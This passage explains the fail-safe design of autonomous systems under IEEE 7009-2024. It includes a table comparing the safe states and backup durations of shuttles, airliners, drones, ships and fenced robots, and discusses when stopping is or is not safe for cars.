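IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, is meant for all these fields. It sets out how to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This could help a buyer compare two emergency stops for the same kind of robot. But a device that reliably cuts all power protects people around a fenced robot and could kill everyone on an airliner, so engineers have to define the safe state for each system before they can judge how well a mechanism reaches it.

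| | Town shuttle | Airliner | Small drone | Cargo ship | Fenced robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safe state | Standing in a suitable place | On the ground at an airport | Landed, or crashed on empty ground | Under control, anchored, or drifting with enough room | Standing still |
| How long the backup must work | Seconds to minutes | Up to hours | Minutes | Minutes to days | Often under a second |
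| Main distance to check | Stopping distance | Distance to an airport | Width of the buffer | Drift before help arrives | How far a person walks before the robot stops |
| Can it wait for remote help? | Usually, once it has stopped | Only while flying on | Only while the battery lasts | Yes, if it can hold its position or has room to drift | Yes |

Three parts of road-vehicle practice depend heavily on being able to stop: the minimal risk condition, which allows a car to give up its task within seconds of a fault; the rule that a car stays where it is if a remote assistant doesn't answer; and the simple verified brake that can override a neural network. An airliner in cruise has no equally simple action to make it safe, so its backup has to be able to fly and land the aircraft. EASA limits learned components because experience and accepted methods are lacking, but the lack of a simple backup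 makes those limits harder to relax.

A car cannot always make itself safe by stopping. On a level crossing or in a tunnel with a fire, it has to keep moving, as a ship does near the shore, because it would be in danger if it stopped. For such places, a team can borrow the ship's approach and let the car enter only if it has enough working power, steering and sensing to get clear.
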